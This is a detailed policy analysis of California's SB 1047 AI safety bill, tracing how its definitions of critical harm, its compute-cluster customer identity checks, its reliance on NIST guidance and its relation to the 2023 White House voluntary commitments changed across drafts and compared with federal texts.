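In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the term "hazardous capability" from the bill. The committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) presented the change as a simplification. The bill had alternated between that term and "critical harm", which it defined only by reference to the list in the definition of "hazardous capability". The committee moved the list to the definition of "critical harm" and rewrote the bill's duties in terms of a model's ability to cause or enable such a harm.

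The wording of the release ban changed more. The February text would have required developers to hold back a model if there was an unreasonable risk that someone "may be able to use" its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. The June text referred to a risk that the model "can cause or enable" such a harm, and the final text to a risk that it "will cause or materially enable" one. Under the final wording, a developer could release a model it had found able to help with an attack, if safeguards made an actual attack unlikely enough.

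Developers still had to assess before release whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The drafters seem to have missed a clause in the final bill, because its instructions for the testing procedure say "causing or enabling", without "materially". Developers therefore had to test for a weaker link between model and harm than the one that would block release.

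The June amendments made mass casualties an alternative to the $500 million damage threshold for cyberattacks and autonomous crime, so a cyberattack on hospitals that killed hundreds of people would qualify without a damage estimate. They also limited autonomous crime to serious or violent felonies. In California, that category includes arson and robbery but generally not fraud, so the provision would not have covered a model that stole $500 million by deception.

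The final version brought fraud back by covering cases where a model acted with limited human oversight and caused death, great bodily injury or loss of property, if the same conduct by a human would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The comparison to a human was necessary because the law has no settled way to attribute intent to a model.

The final bill counted a cyberattack only if the model conducted it or provided "precise instructions" for it, which made the item narrower than the order's example. A model that found a flaw in a power company's software, but left the attackers to work out how to exploit it, would probably not have met this test. The final text also covered a harm only if the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had materially contributed to it. If someone combined the model with other software, the harm counted only if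 the model had materially contributed to that software's ability to cause it.

### A model that repeats public information

Suppose a model tells a user facts about a dangerous pathogen that are already in library textbooks, and the user goes on to cause mass casualties. Under the introduced bill, this would not have shown a hazardous capability, because the user could have caused the harm about as easily without the model. This test is the bill's closest match in substance to the order, whose weapons example also compares how hard a task is with and without the model. But the order worded the comparison differently and applied it only to weapons.

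The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought the bill's comparison excluded too many harms. The committee wrote that the bill might not cover an autonomous robot that went on a stabbing spree, because the model's creator could just as easily have picked up a knife. Wiener and the sponsors had meant to exclude only information that people could easily find elsewhere. The committee therefore replaced the comparison with an exclusion for harms from information that was "otherwise publicly accessible".

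The committee called its solution imperfect. The solution gave AI developers some of the protection that websites have under Section 230, the federal law that shields them from liability for what their users post. It also did not address online information that came from another advanced AI model. Wiener agreed to keep working on the clause, and the final text required the information to be "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than a covered model. This fixed most of the second problem, but the text leaves unclear whether a web page repeating a covered model's answer is a separate source.

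Textbook facts would have been excluded under every version of the bill. A harder case is a model that gathers facts from fifty specialist papers, resolves their contradictions and coaches a beginner through the work. The bill as introduced would have counted this as a hazardous capability if the coaching made mass casualties significantly easier to cause. Under the final bill, the exclusion depends on whether "information" means the separate facts or the assembled advice. A developer could argue that the facts were all public, but an ordinary person could not have found the assembled advice anywhere else, so the exclusion would not apply under that second reading.

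The second reading fits the clause's purpose better, and the words "ordinary person" support it, since few people can use specialist papers. But the introduced bill was explicit on this point. When the committee closed the gap for robots, it made the rule less certain for expert coaching, which is one of the main ways a model could help someone make a weapon.

### A cyberattack causing $400 million in damage

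If criminals used a covered model to black out a city, causing $400 million of damage but few casualties, the attack would have fallen below the bill's $500 million cyber threshold in every version. A second, related attack of the same size would have brought the total to $800 million, above the threshold. The state's Attorney General could also have argued that the first attack alone belonged in the open category because its damage was comparable in severity to $500 million. A court would probably have resisted, because that reading would make the threshold almost meaningless and the category was for "other" harms. The order had no such cutoff, so its example covered a model that could enable a powerful cyberattack, whatever the damage.

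The $500 million damage threshold would have mattered more after an attack than before a release. Testers can find out whether a model can break into a grid operator's systems, but not whether the resulting blackout would cost $400 million or $600 million, because that depends on things like the weather and the speed of repairs. A developer whose model could break into those systems would have been unwise to assume that the damage would stay below the threshold.

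In a letter supporting the bill, which the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted, the Future of Life Institute called the $500 million damage threshold "remarkably high" and "extremely challenging to practically assess in preliminary testing". It recommended dropping the figure for both cyberattacks and autonomous crime, and wanted developers to assess and reduce the risk from any model that could facilitate attacks on critical infrastructure, whatever the likely damage. The institute also objected that the weapons item counted only mass casualties, not property damage. A radiological weapon that made a business district unusable without killing many people, for example, could have qualified only under the open category.

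The committee recorded no direct reply from Wiener. The closest thing to a defence is on the bill's campaign site, where *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* stresses that the bill "only addresses extreme risks". A high figure supported that claim and helped against opponents who thought the bill covered everything. But it did not address the institute's point about testing, because a developer still had no way to measure a model against the figure.

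Legislators kept the $500 million threshold and did not add property damage to the weapons item, but their June change on mass casualties removed the need to estimate damage in the deadliest cases. The bill would also have raised the threshold each year for inflation. At 3 per cent a year, it would have reached about $580 million after five increases. In August, the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047* (2024), a summary of the amended bill, gave the $500 million figure without repeating the objection. Wiener's later bill, SB 53, moved further from the institute's position on money. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it defined catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

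## Identity checks for customers of large computing clusters

SB 1047's drafters copied whole phrases from federal text for the rules on large computing clusters, though they mostly wrote their own list of harms. They applied the copied phrases to different customers than the federal text did. Much of that federal text came from a 2021 order that did not mention AI.

### Rented servers and foreign hackers

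On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the business of renting out servers on which customers run their own software. Trump (2021), in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, found that foreign hackers were renting American servers for their attacks and moving to new ones before investigators could get records. Foreign resellers, who rent capacity from American companies and rent it out again, made the hackers even harder to trace.

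The order gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules requiring American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do. Providers would have to record the customer's name, address and national identification number, the means and source of payment, and the email address and telephone details used for verification. They would also have to record the IP addresses from which the customer used or managed the account, with the date and time of each use. Commerce could bar or restrict accounts held by particular foreigners, or by anyone in a country with many offenders.

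Trump based the order on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. The order's identity checks therefore applied only to foreign customers.

Commerce missed the deadline. It asked for public input in September 2021 and received 21 comments, but it had still not proposed a rule when Biden signed the 2023 order.

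### AI training joins the federal scheme

Section 4.2(c) of the 2023 order gave Commerce 90 days to propose a rule requiring cloud providers to tell the department whenever a foreign person paid them to train a large AI model that might be useful in cyberattacks. Developers had a separate duty to report. Until Commerce defined such models, the order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations on a very large cluster.

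Under Section 4.2(d), American providers would have to make sure that their foreign resellers checked customers too. For these checks, the order repeated the 2021 list of records almost word for word but left out the national identification number.

Commerce responded to both orders with a single proposal on 29 January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required every provider to write an identification programme, update it each year and certify it to the department. Providers would also have had to identify anyone who controlled a corporate customer or owned at least 25 per cent of it. They would have had to keep the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account.

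A provider would have had 15 days to report a transaction that could result in a foreign person training a model of the kind described. The report would have included the estimated number of operations, the planned dates, the type of chip and the security measures protecting the model's weights. In one of the bureau's examples of a reportable transaction, an American company invests in a foreign one, partly in computing credits, and has reason to believe that the credits will be used to train such a model. The proposal did not set a threshold for the number of operations, because Commerce planned to publish the technical conditions separately.

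### What the drafters copied

Wiener introduced SB 1047 nine days later. Section 22604 of the introduced text required cluster operators to obtain a customer's "means and source of payment", and then listed the same details in the same sequence as the federal orders, from the financial institution and credit card number to the "virtual currency wallet or wallet address identifier". The items on contact details and internet addresses follow the federal wording almost as closely. The matching sequence is very unlikely to have arisen independently, so it is strong evidence that the list was copied from the federal orders.

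The list appears in both executive orders and, with changes, in Commerce's proposal. The proposal left out the financial institution, which the bill includes, so the bill's drafters probably copied one of the orders. Only the 2023 order contains the bill's definition of a computing cluster, where the definition and the payment details are on consecutive pages of the Federal Register. The drafters probably worked from that order, although most of the payment wording dates from 2021.

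SB 294, Wiener's September 2023 sketch, already included the idea of checking cloud customers. The 2021 order was more than two years old by then.

The bill's definition of a computing cluster matches the 2023 order's just as closely, except that it omits the condition about a single data centre. The order, as printed in the Federal Register, covers machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s". Two machines are "transitively" connected if a chain of links joins them, even without a direct link. The cluster must also have a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

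The introduced bill also mistakenly omitted "per second" from the networking speed, giving it as "over 100 gigabits". The March version, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee described it, restored those words. It also changed the computing capacity from 10^20 operations per second to "at least" that number. Read literally, the order and the introduced bill had covered only clusters with exactly that capacity.

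Removing the single data centre condition closed a loophole. Under the order, an operator could have split its chips between two neighbouring buildings, and each half might have been too small to count. The bill would have treated the two halves as one cluster if a fast enough network joined them. The bill is less clear about how far apart the buildings could be, since a court might have taken "data center networking" to mean only the connections within one site.

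### How large a cluster had to be

A leading AI chip of the time could perform roughly 10^15 operations per second, so a cluster at the threshold would have had about

10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 10^5, or 100,000 chips.

Such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days at full rate, or 29 days at a more realistic 40 per cent of that rate.

The two thresholds left a gap. A cluster of 25,000 such chips, a quarter of the threshold size, could have trained a covered model in just under four months at 40 per cent of its maximum rate. Section 22604 would not have required its operator to ask who the customer was. The 2023 order had the same gap, because its interim test for reporting a foreign customer's training run required both 10^26 operations and a cluster that met the size threshold.

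Neither text specified how precise the arithmetic had to be. Less precise arithmetic can double a chip's speed, so an operator with 50,000 chips might have reached the threshold if its speed was measured at lower precision but not at higher precision.

### From foreign customers to large ones

The federal rules selected customers by nationality, while the bill selected them by how much computing they used.

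| | 2021 order | 2023 order, section 4.2(c) and (d) | Commerce proposal | Introduced bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose identity to check | Foreign customers of American providers | Foreign customers of foreign resellers | Both groups, and their foreign owners | Any customer using enough computing to train a covered model |
| How long to keep records | Not specified | Not specified | Two years after last use or closure | Seven years |
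| What the government receives | No routine reports on customers | Reports on foreigners' large training runs | The same, within 15 days | Records on request |
| Limits on third parties' access to records | Yes | Yes | Yes | None in section 22604 |

Commerce's proposal would have required a student in Berlin with a free trial account to prove her identity, while an American company renting an entire cluster would only have had to satisfy the provider that it was American. SB 1047 would have required an identity check for the company but not for the student.

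The bill's duties applied when a customer used "compute resources that would be sufficient to train a covered model", even if the customer used them for something else, such as simulating the weather. The operator had to ask for the customer's business purpose, confirm the details every year, and give its records to the Frontier Model Division or the Attorney General on request.

Section 22604 had drafting flaws. The duties began when a customer used enough computing, but the operator had to collect details from a "prospective" customer, so it would have had to guess which new customers would later use that much. The operator also had to assess whether the customer intended to "deploy" a covered model, although the test for coverage concerned training one.

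Wiener told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the checks would help prevent misuse by "malicious actors and geopolitical adversaries". The federal government had also been concerned about geopolitical adversaries, but Commerce's proposal was better designed to find them. The bill did not expressly require operators to identify a customer's owners, so a foreign government could have rented a cluster through a Californian company and supplied only that company's details.

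The operator also had to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown" in an emergency. This duty was separate from the developer's shutdown duty and mattered most if the developer refused to act or had lost control of the model. The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the operation of a covered model, and a covered model as one that "was trained" with enough computation, so it is unclear whether the introduced text could have been used to require the ability to stop a training run partway through.

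Section 22604 did not define an emergency or specify who could declare one. Elsewhere, the bill required the Frontier Model Division to describe the kinds of AI incident that would probably justify a state of emergency, and it let a court order a shutdown after harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The federal approach was to cut off particular customers. After an investigation, Commerce could restrict a foreign person's account for up to a year, and it could renew the restriction.

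### Privacy and cost

*A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services*, a note by the law firm Wiley, warned that the 2021 order could expand the government's ability to track people who used internet services. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, supported the federal rules' goal but argued that collecting and sharing customer information would create new privacy risks.

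The limit to foreign customers protected Americans less than it seemed to, because a provider had to collect information from everyone to find out who was foreign. Commerce replied that many providers already collected most of this information. It also dropped the national identification number after commenters objected to the burden.

Privacy was a weaker objection to SB 1047 than to Commerce's proposal, because the bill applied only to customers who used an enormous amount of computing, and few private individuals spend tens of millions of dollars on cloud services. The bill also left the records with the operator unless the state asked for them, while Commerce wanted a report on every relevant training run. But the drafters copied the federal list of personal details without the requirement to limit third parties' access to them. That requirement was worth copying too, since the bill had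 operators keep the records for seven years.

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that its proposal would cost the industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because the bureau did not know how many companies resold cloud services. Its low estimate assumed 25 affected providers, and its high estimate added all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the country, although the bureau thought most of them did not sell such services. It put the cost of checking one new customer at about $39, or 20 minutes of a manager's time.

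California's checks would have cost very little compared with the computing itself, even if a manager spent several weeks assessing a customer's plans. Keeping records of every administrative login for seven years and building an emergency shutdown system would have cost more, but only operators of the largest clusters would have had to do either.

The penalties also differed. Under the federal proposal, a provider could have faced a civil penalty of $250,000 or twice the transaction's value, whichever was greater, and wilful violations could have led to prison. SB 1047 as introduced set penalties as a share of the model's development cost. This made sense for a developer, but a cluster operator would have paid a penalty based on what its customer had spent.

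### Whether a state should do this

Several commenters told Commerce that capable attackers would evade identity checks, and others warned that foreign customers would move to foreign providers. ITIF made both points, calling the federal measures ineffective and bad for American competitiveness. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called the identity checks an important step despite their limitations. But they wanted Commerce to hold back the rules on monitoring AI training until allies had adopted matching ones.

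If the federal government needed allies to make customer checks work, California had even less reason to expect them to work on its own. The industry coalition opposing SB 1047 stressed "the need to follow federal guidance on certain issues that transcend national borders". It was objecting to the whole bill, but its point applies especially well to customer checks, because a state attorney general who receives a list of customers has no intelligence files to compare it with.

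Wiener's general answer was that California had to act because joint action by the White House and Congress was doubtful. A narrower defence is that section 22604 treated foreign and American customers alike, so it looked more like ordinary business regulation than a state foreign policy. An operator could also have complied with both sets of rules by collecting the longer list of details and keeping it for the longer period. The bill therefore probably would not have interfered with national security policy, though it probably would not have done much to stop a foreign government either.

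### Where the federal rule stands

Commerce accepted comments on its proposal until 29 April 2024 and does not appear to have issued a final rule since. Until it does, providers do not have to carry out the proposed checks.

Commerce could still finish the proposed identity checks under Trump's 2021 order, but it would need another legal basis for the proposed reports on AI training. Trump's revocation of the 2023 order in January 2025 removed the instructions on AI training reports and foreign resellers. He did not revoke his own 2021 order, which still tells Commerce to propose identity checks for foreign customers. *House Document 119-13*, a presidential message to the U.S. Congress that first met in January 2025, described the cyber threat as a "continuing national emergency" and cited the 2021 order.

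## NIST guidance and industry best practice as legal standards

SB 1047's drafters could copy existing federal text for the computing threshold and the customer checks, but in February 2024 federal agencies had written little about how to test the most capable models for safety. The introduced bill instead required developers to follow whatever guidance NIST and others issued, including guidance not yet written.

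### The federal guidance

Congress told NIST to work on AI risk in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework sorts the work into four functions: govern (decide who is responsible), map (identify the risks), measure, and manage. The passages quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee show that it covers risks whether they are short-term or long-term, local or systemic, likely or remote. The framework is voluntary and sets no maximum acceptable level of risk, so a company can follow it badly without failing a defined standard.

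Section 4.1 of the 2023 order gave NIST 270 days, until late July 2024, to write a generative AI companion to the framework and guidelines for red-team tests, especially of dual-use foundation models. NIST also had to start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, with a focus on cybersecurity and biosecurity, and help provide testing environments. The order described this work as a way to promote industry consensus standards, but gave NIST no power to enforce them.

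The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST to do much of this work. Senator Scott Wiener's office called the institute's consortium the nation's first body dedicated to AI measurements and evaluations.

### Covered guidance, foreseeable risks and jury instructions

As introduced, the bill defined "covered guidance" to include applicable guidance from NIST and the planned Frontier Model Division, and applicable safety standards from standards bodies. The definition also covered "industry best practices", which included the precautions and testing procedures used by developers of comparable models, and any practices generally recognised by experts in universities or nonprofits.

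A developer had to "incorporate" all of this when deciding, before training, whether it could rule out a hazardous capability. If it could not, it had to "implement" all of it until it could. Because of the word "all," if two companies tested for the same danger in different ways, a third apparently had to use both methods. The bill also required the Frontier Model Division to set up confidential forums where developers could share safety practices without breaking antitrust law. A practice discussed there could have become a duty even for a company that had not attended.

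Under another rule, a positive safety determination did not protect a developer that got it wrong by ignoring a reasonably foreseeable risk or a foreseeable weakness in its tests. A risk counted as foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model had identified it by the time of release. It also counted if it had been identified by the AI Safety Institute, the Frontier Model Division, or an independent testing or standards body cited by either.

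In an ordinary negligence case, a court asks what a sensible person in the defendant's position would have foreseen. Under the bill, the question was instead what other developers had found, which is easier to settle with documents. But the bill did not require those findings to have been published, so on a literal reading, a company could have lost its protection over a danger that a competitor had discovered and kept secret. The timing was also awkward, because a developer might make its determination before training, while foreseeability depended on what others knew at release, many months later.

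The bill also prepared for lawsuits by people whom a model had injured. The Frontier Model Division had to draft model jury instructions, the standard text a judge reads to jurors about the law, and submit them to the Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts. The Division had to consider five factors:

- the rigour and detail of the protocol that the developer had faithfully carried out
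- whether that protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to the policies of comparable developers
- the quality of its safeguards and tests for the capability that caused the injury
- whether following its own protocol might have prevented the harm
- how carefully it had investigated and measured the risks.

The comparison with other developers made the leading companies' safety policies a standard for the rest. That standard was only relative, so if every company had a weak protocol, a weak protocol would have been "comparable".

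### One company publishes a test and another ignores it

Suppose Company A publishes a new test for biological risk, which measures whether a model can coach a beginner through difficult laboratory work. Company B is training a comparable model at the time and later releases it without running the test.

Under NIST's voluntary framework alone, Company B has broken no rule, even if NIST recommends the test the next day. Victims can sue under California's general law of negligence only after the model has helped someone cause harm. They can then cite the test as evidence of what a careful developer would have done.

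Under the introduced bill, the answer depends on whether Company B had made a positive safety determination. Without one, it had to implement all covered guidance, so a court would have to decide whether the test was already an industry best practice. Company B would argue that one firm's new test is not yet an industry practice. The Attorney General would reply that the definition expressly included "testing procedures undertaken by developers of comparable models".

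If the Attorney General won, Company B would have violated the bill even if its model was harmless. The penalty for a first violation could have reached $10 million if the model cost $100 million to develop, excluding labour. The Attorney General would also have had to sue, because the introduced text said the Attorney General "shall commence" a lawsuit given reasonable cause to believe there was a violation. Company B would have had very little defence once NIST adopted the test.

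If Company B had made a determination before training, the foreseeability rule would matter more. Company A's paper would probably identify a weakness in capability testing by explaining what older tests had missed, although publishing a test does not in itself identify a risk. Company B's determination would then have been unreasonable if its model had the hazardous capability. If the model did not have it, the determination would have been accurate, and skipping the test would have had no consequences for Company B under this rule.

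The final text passed by the California Legislature said only that a developer "shall consider" industry best practices and applicable guidance. Company B could have read the paper, decided that its own tests covered the same danger, and gone ahead. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi read the August text similarly and described the state's guidance on preventing risks as not mandatory.

If Company B had never looked at the paper, it would have breached the duty to consider best practices. But the final bill allowed a civil penalty for that breach only if it caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. After a disaster, a court deciding whether Company B had taken reasonable care could still have compared its protocol with Company A's.

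### Unfinished guidance and vague terms

The industry coalition objected that nobody knew what would qualify as "industry best practices" or which organisations counted as standards bodies. It also told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the federal work was unfinished. The coalition wanted the state to wait for the AI Safety Institute to complete its work before considering safety protocols tied to the institute's standards.

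The argument that the legislature should wait for the institute to finish was weaker, because new models will keep needing new tests. A legislature that waits for complete guidance will never act. When NIST published the companion for generative AI in July 2024, as the order required, the institute's guidance on the misuse of powerful models was still a first draft.

The complaint about vagueness was harder to answer. According to the committee, Wiener left the definition open on purpose. He thought it was too early to specify all the right guidelines, or even to name the organisations that would write them, because the field would keep changing. That is a good reason for a statute to refer to future standards, but not to make developers follow every one of them, because a company facing a penalty needs to be able to find out what the rules are on a given day. The committee found the wording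 "arguably overly vague", and Wiener agreed to keep working on it.

### From "implement" to "consider"

LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) lists ten amended versions of the bill. The table follows the guidance rules through four texts.

| | February | 16 April | June | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's duty | Incorporate and implement all covered guidance | The same, but only "applicable" guidance when assessing a model before training | Consider applicable guidance | Consider best practices and applicable guidance |
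| Sources of guidance | NIST, the state division, comparable developers, outside experts, standards bodies | NIST, the state division, comparable developers | NIST, the state division, other reputable standards bodies | Industry practice, the AI Safety Institute, NIST, a state agency, other reputable standards bodies |
| Foreseeability rule | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Comparison with other developers | In proposed jury instructions | In proposed jury instructions | In proposed jury instructions | In the bill, as a factor for courts |

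In April the California Legislature partly addressed the complaint about vagueness. It removed outside experts and standards bodies from the definition and limited the rest to material relevant to managing the risks of models that might have hazardous capabilities. It also let the Attorney General decide whether to sue and made explicit that the Judicial Council could decline to adopt the jury instructions. But the bill still referred to comparable developers, so the argument between Company B and the Attorney General would have gone much the same way.

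The larger change came in June, when the California Assembly's privacy committee removed the exemption for models that developers had judged safe. The foreseeability rule had served only to decide when a developer could rely on that judgement, so the committee removed it too. It also replaced the duty to implement covered guidance with a duty to consider guidance. The committee then defended the bill by saying that its risk assessments "broadly align with national and international guidelines".

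The final version restored industry best practices to the list of things to consider. It also dropped the jury instructions and put the comparison with other developers into the bill's text, where it was "relevant but not conclusive" to whether a developer had taken reasonable care. The comparison now had a firmer legal basis than in February, when it was only one factor to consider in drafting jury instructions that the Judicial Council might never adopt.

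### The institute after the veto

In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, it remained part of NIST and became the industry's main contact in the federal government for testing and joint research. Trump had already revoked the order that called for the testing guidance. The revocation did not cancel the Risk Management Framework, which NIST had published before the order. But in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

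The center continued to test models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* announced in May 2026 that the center would evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release. Officials had renegotiated the center's earlier partnerships to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the agreements as part of a change of direction at the White House.

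The center's director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*, and the director of NIST took over temporarily. NIST now uses yet another name, CAISSI, on its news page. It is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for evaluating "uplift", meaning how much an AI system adds to what people could do without it.

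The executive branch could make these changes alone because no statute governs the center. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that writing the center into law would help protect it from political influence and a hostile administration. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by two members of Congress, has a section on the center. One of the two, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

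Under the introduced version of SB 1047, federal officials could have changed Californian developers' duties without a vote in the state legislature. NIST could have added a duty by publishing guidance or removed one by withdrawing it. After a withdrawal, developers would still have had to follow the state division's guidance and the practices of comparable companies. Additions might have caused more trouble, because NIST writes voluntary guidance as advice, often in general terms, and California would have enforced it with penalties that NIST did not have in mind when writing it.

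The change of name would also have raised a question about the foreseeability rule, which specifically mentioned the AI Safety Institute. A court would probably have treated the renamed center as the same body, but a developer could have argued otherwise. In April 2024 the drafters replaced the institute with NIST in the rule, which was safer, and in June the Assembly committee removed the rule. The final bill, which came about nine months before the institute was renamed, named both bodies, but the wording mattered little because developers only had to consider the guidance either one published.

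California could have kept a strong duty without depending on federal officials by requiring developers to follow a particular edition of NIST's guidance and letting a state agency decide whether to adopt each revision. The final bill gave the Government Operations Agency similar control over the compute threshold, but it required developers only to consider the agency's safety guidance.

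## The 2023 White House voluntary commitments

SB 1047 referred to industry best practices without listing any. The closest thing to a list was the eight promises that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made to the White House on 21 July 2023. Wiener later argued that his bill codified what the largest companies had already promised. That was roughly true of its testing and security duties, but the bill would also have required companies to hold back a dangerous model, which they had not promised to do in July 2023.

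### Eight promises and a scope clause

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sorts the promises under safety, security and trust. The companies agreed to:

1. red-team new models for every major public release, with help from independent experts
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments, through a forum or something similar
3. protect the weights of unreleased models against hackers and disloyal staff
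4. reward outsiders who report weaknesses, for example through bug bounties
5. label AI-made audio and images, with watermarks or records of origin
6. publish reports on each major new model's abilities, limits and safety tests
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The testing promise is the most detailed. Companies agreed to test for bias and discrimination, and to examine whether a model could make biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to develop, help people find and exploit software flaws, control physical systems, or copy itself. Nuclear weapons are missing from this list, though both the 2023 order and SB 1047 included them, so the bill's drafters probably took their weapons item from somewhere else.

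Where the commitments mentioned particular models, a scope clause limited them to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", a frontier that included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* describes this explicit focus on frontier models as notable. SB 1047 had the same focus but set a numerical threshold. The White House document gave no measure of power, and "current" could have meant either July 2023 or the day of a model's release. If it meant the day of release, a company slightly behind the leader would never have had to test anything.

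Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), a law firm's note, describes their promises as mirroring the July ones. But *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the White House had rewritten the scope clause to cover any model more powerful than the signing company's own best one. Under the July wording, Salesforce's promise to test would have applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

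SB 1047's fixed threshold would have covered some models that the September commitments did not. Suppose a company had already trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and then released a slightly weaker one trained with 2 × 10^26. The commitments would not have applied to the second model, but the final bill would have covered it if its training cost more than $100 million.

The companies intended the promises to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The White House called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", so it expected law to replace them. However, it was thinking of federal action rather than a state bill.

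### Which promises have a counterpart in the bill

SB 1047 and the voluntary commitments share no distinctive wording, so the evidence that the bill came from the commitments consists of the California Senate Judiciary Committee's statements, the matching structure of the two texts and their plain resemblance.

| Promise | Closest provision in SB 1047 | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Tests for hazardous capabilities, later for critical harm | Committee statement, matching structure |
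| Information sharing | Confidential forums for developers in early versions, and incident reports to the state | Committee statement, matching structure for the forums |
| Protection of model weights | Cybersecurity safeguards before training begins | Committee statement, matching structure |
| Rewards for reporting weaknesses | No equivalent duty | Committee statement only |
| Labelling of AI-made content | None | None |
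| Public reports on models | Published safety protocol and audit report in the final version | Resemblance |
| Research on societal risks | None | None |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | None | None |

In an April 2024 analysis, the California Senate Judiciary Committee found that the White House commitments "track with" the bill's safety duties. It quoted the first four commitments as the relevant ones and concluded that the companies facing regulation had "committed to implementing similar safeguards". It also cited US Senate testimony by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in favour of safety testing. The committee was answering critics who called the duties unworkable, and it never stated that the bill's drafters had worked from the White House document.

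The committee also made the commitments look closer to the bill than they were. It quoted a White House fact sheet in which the companies commit to testing "their AI systems before their release", without the clause from the full text that limits which systems this covers. A legislator who read only the committee's analysis would have thought that the companies had promised to test everything. One of the four promises the committee quoted, to reward outsiders who find flaws, had no counterpart in the bill. The bill's whistleblower protections were only loosely similar, because they shielded employees from retaliation and did not invite outsiders to look for problems.

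The most distinctive match between the commitments and the introduced bill is the forum for sharing safety practices. The companies had promised to set up or join one, and the bill required the Frontier Model Division to run confidential ones. The final bill dropped the forums. Its main disclosure requirement was to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours, which is narrower and much firmer than the companies' promise to "work toward" sharing information.

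One provision of the bill looks a little like labelling. Developers had to make sure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace a model's actions and any resulting critical harm back to the model. This was meant to let investigators find out what had caused a disaster, rather than to show viewers that a picture was artificial. Under the March version, harm also had to be traceable to "any user responsible", whereas under the White House document a watermark "need not include any identifying user information".

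SB 1047 omitted some of the White House commitments because Wiener limited the bill to catastrophic harms. Bias, privacy and fake images were outside its scope, so it would not have required developers to research them.

### Had the companies already promised it?

When the Assembly passed the bill in August 2024, Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted him as saying that it "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made" (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*). Earlier that month, in a letter reported by TIME, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig had argued for the bill more carefully, writing that large developers had already committed to many of its safety measures.

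SB 1047 and the 2023 White House commitments had much the same expectations for testing powerful new models for biological and cyber dangers around their release and for protecting model weights from theft. A company that thoroughly kept both of these commitments would have done a good part of the work that SB 1047 required.

SB 1047 required more than the voluntary commitments at nearly every other stage. Its duties began before training, while the commitments mostly covered finished models. The July 2023 document has no counterpart to the bill's requirements on shutdown, later modification by others, record-keeping, yearly audits and signed statements of compliance.

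The White House commitments and the final bill differ most in what a company must do after a bad test result. Suppose red-teamers find that a new model gives a beginner substantial help with a biological weapon. Under the commitments, the company has done its main duty by testing, though it should also report publicly on the tests as far as it responsibly can. According to the document's introduction, companies have "a duty to make sure their products are safe" before release, but none of the eight promises defines "safe" or commits a company to delay release. Under the final bill, the company would have had to take reasonable care to add safeguards, and it could not have released the model while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

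Wiener could have relied on the Seoul commitments for this point, because they covered when to withhold a model. However, they came too late to inspire the bill's original ban on release.

The promises went further than the bill in a few places. The companies had agreed to use independent experts in red-teaming. The final bill would have let them do all the testing themselves, though they would have had to record tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat. They had promised a programme to detect disloyal staff, which the bill did not specifically mention. They had also promised to publish safety evaluations for each major model. The bill would have required them to publish redacted copies of the protocol and the audit report, but not the test results.

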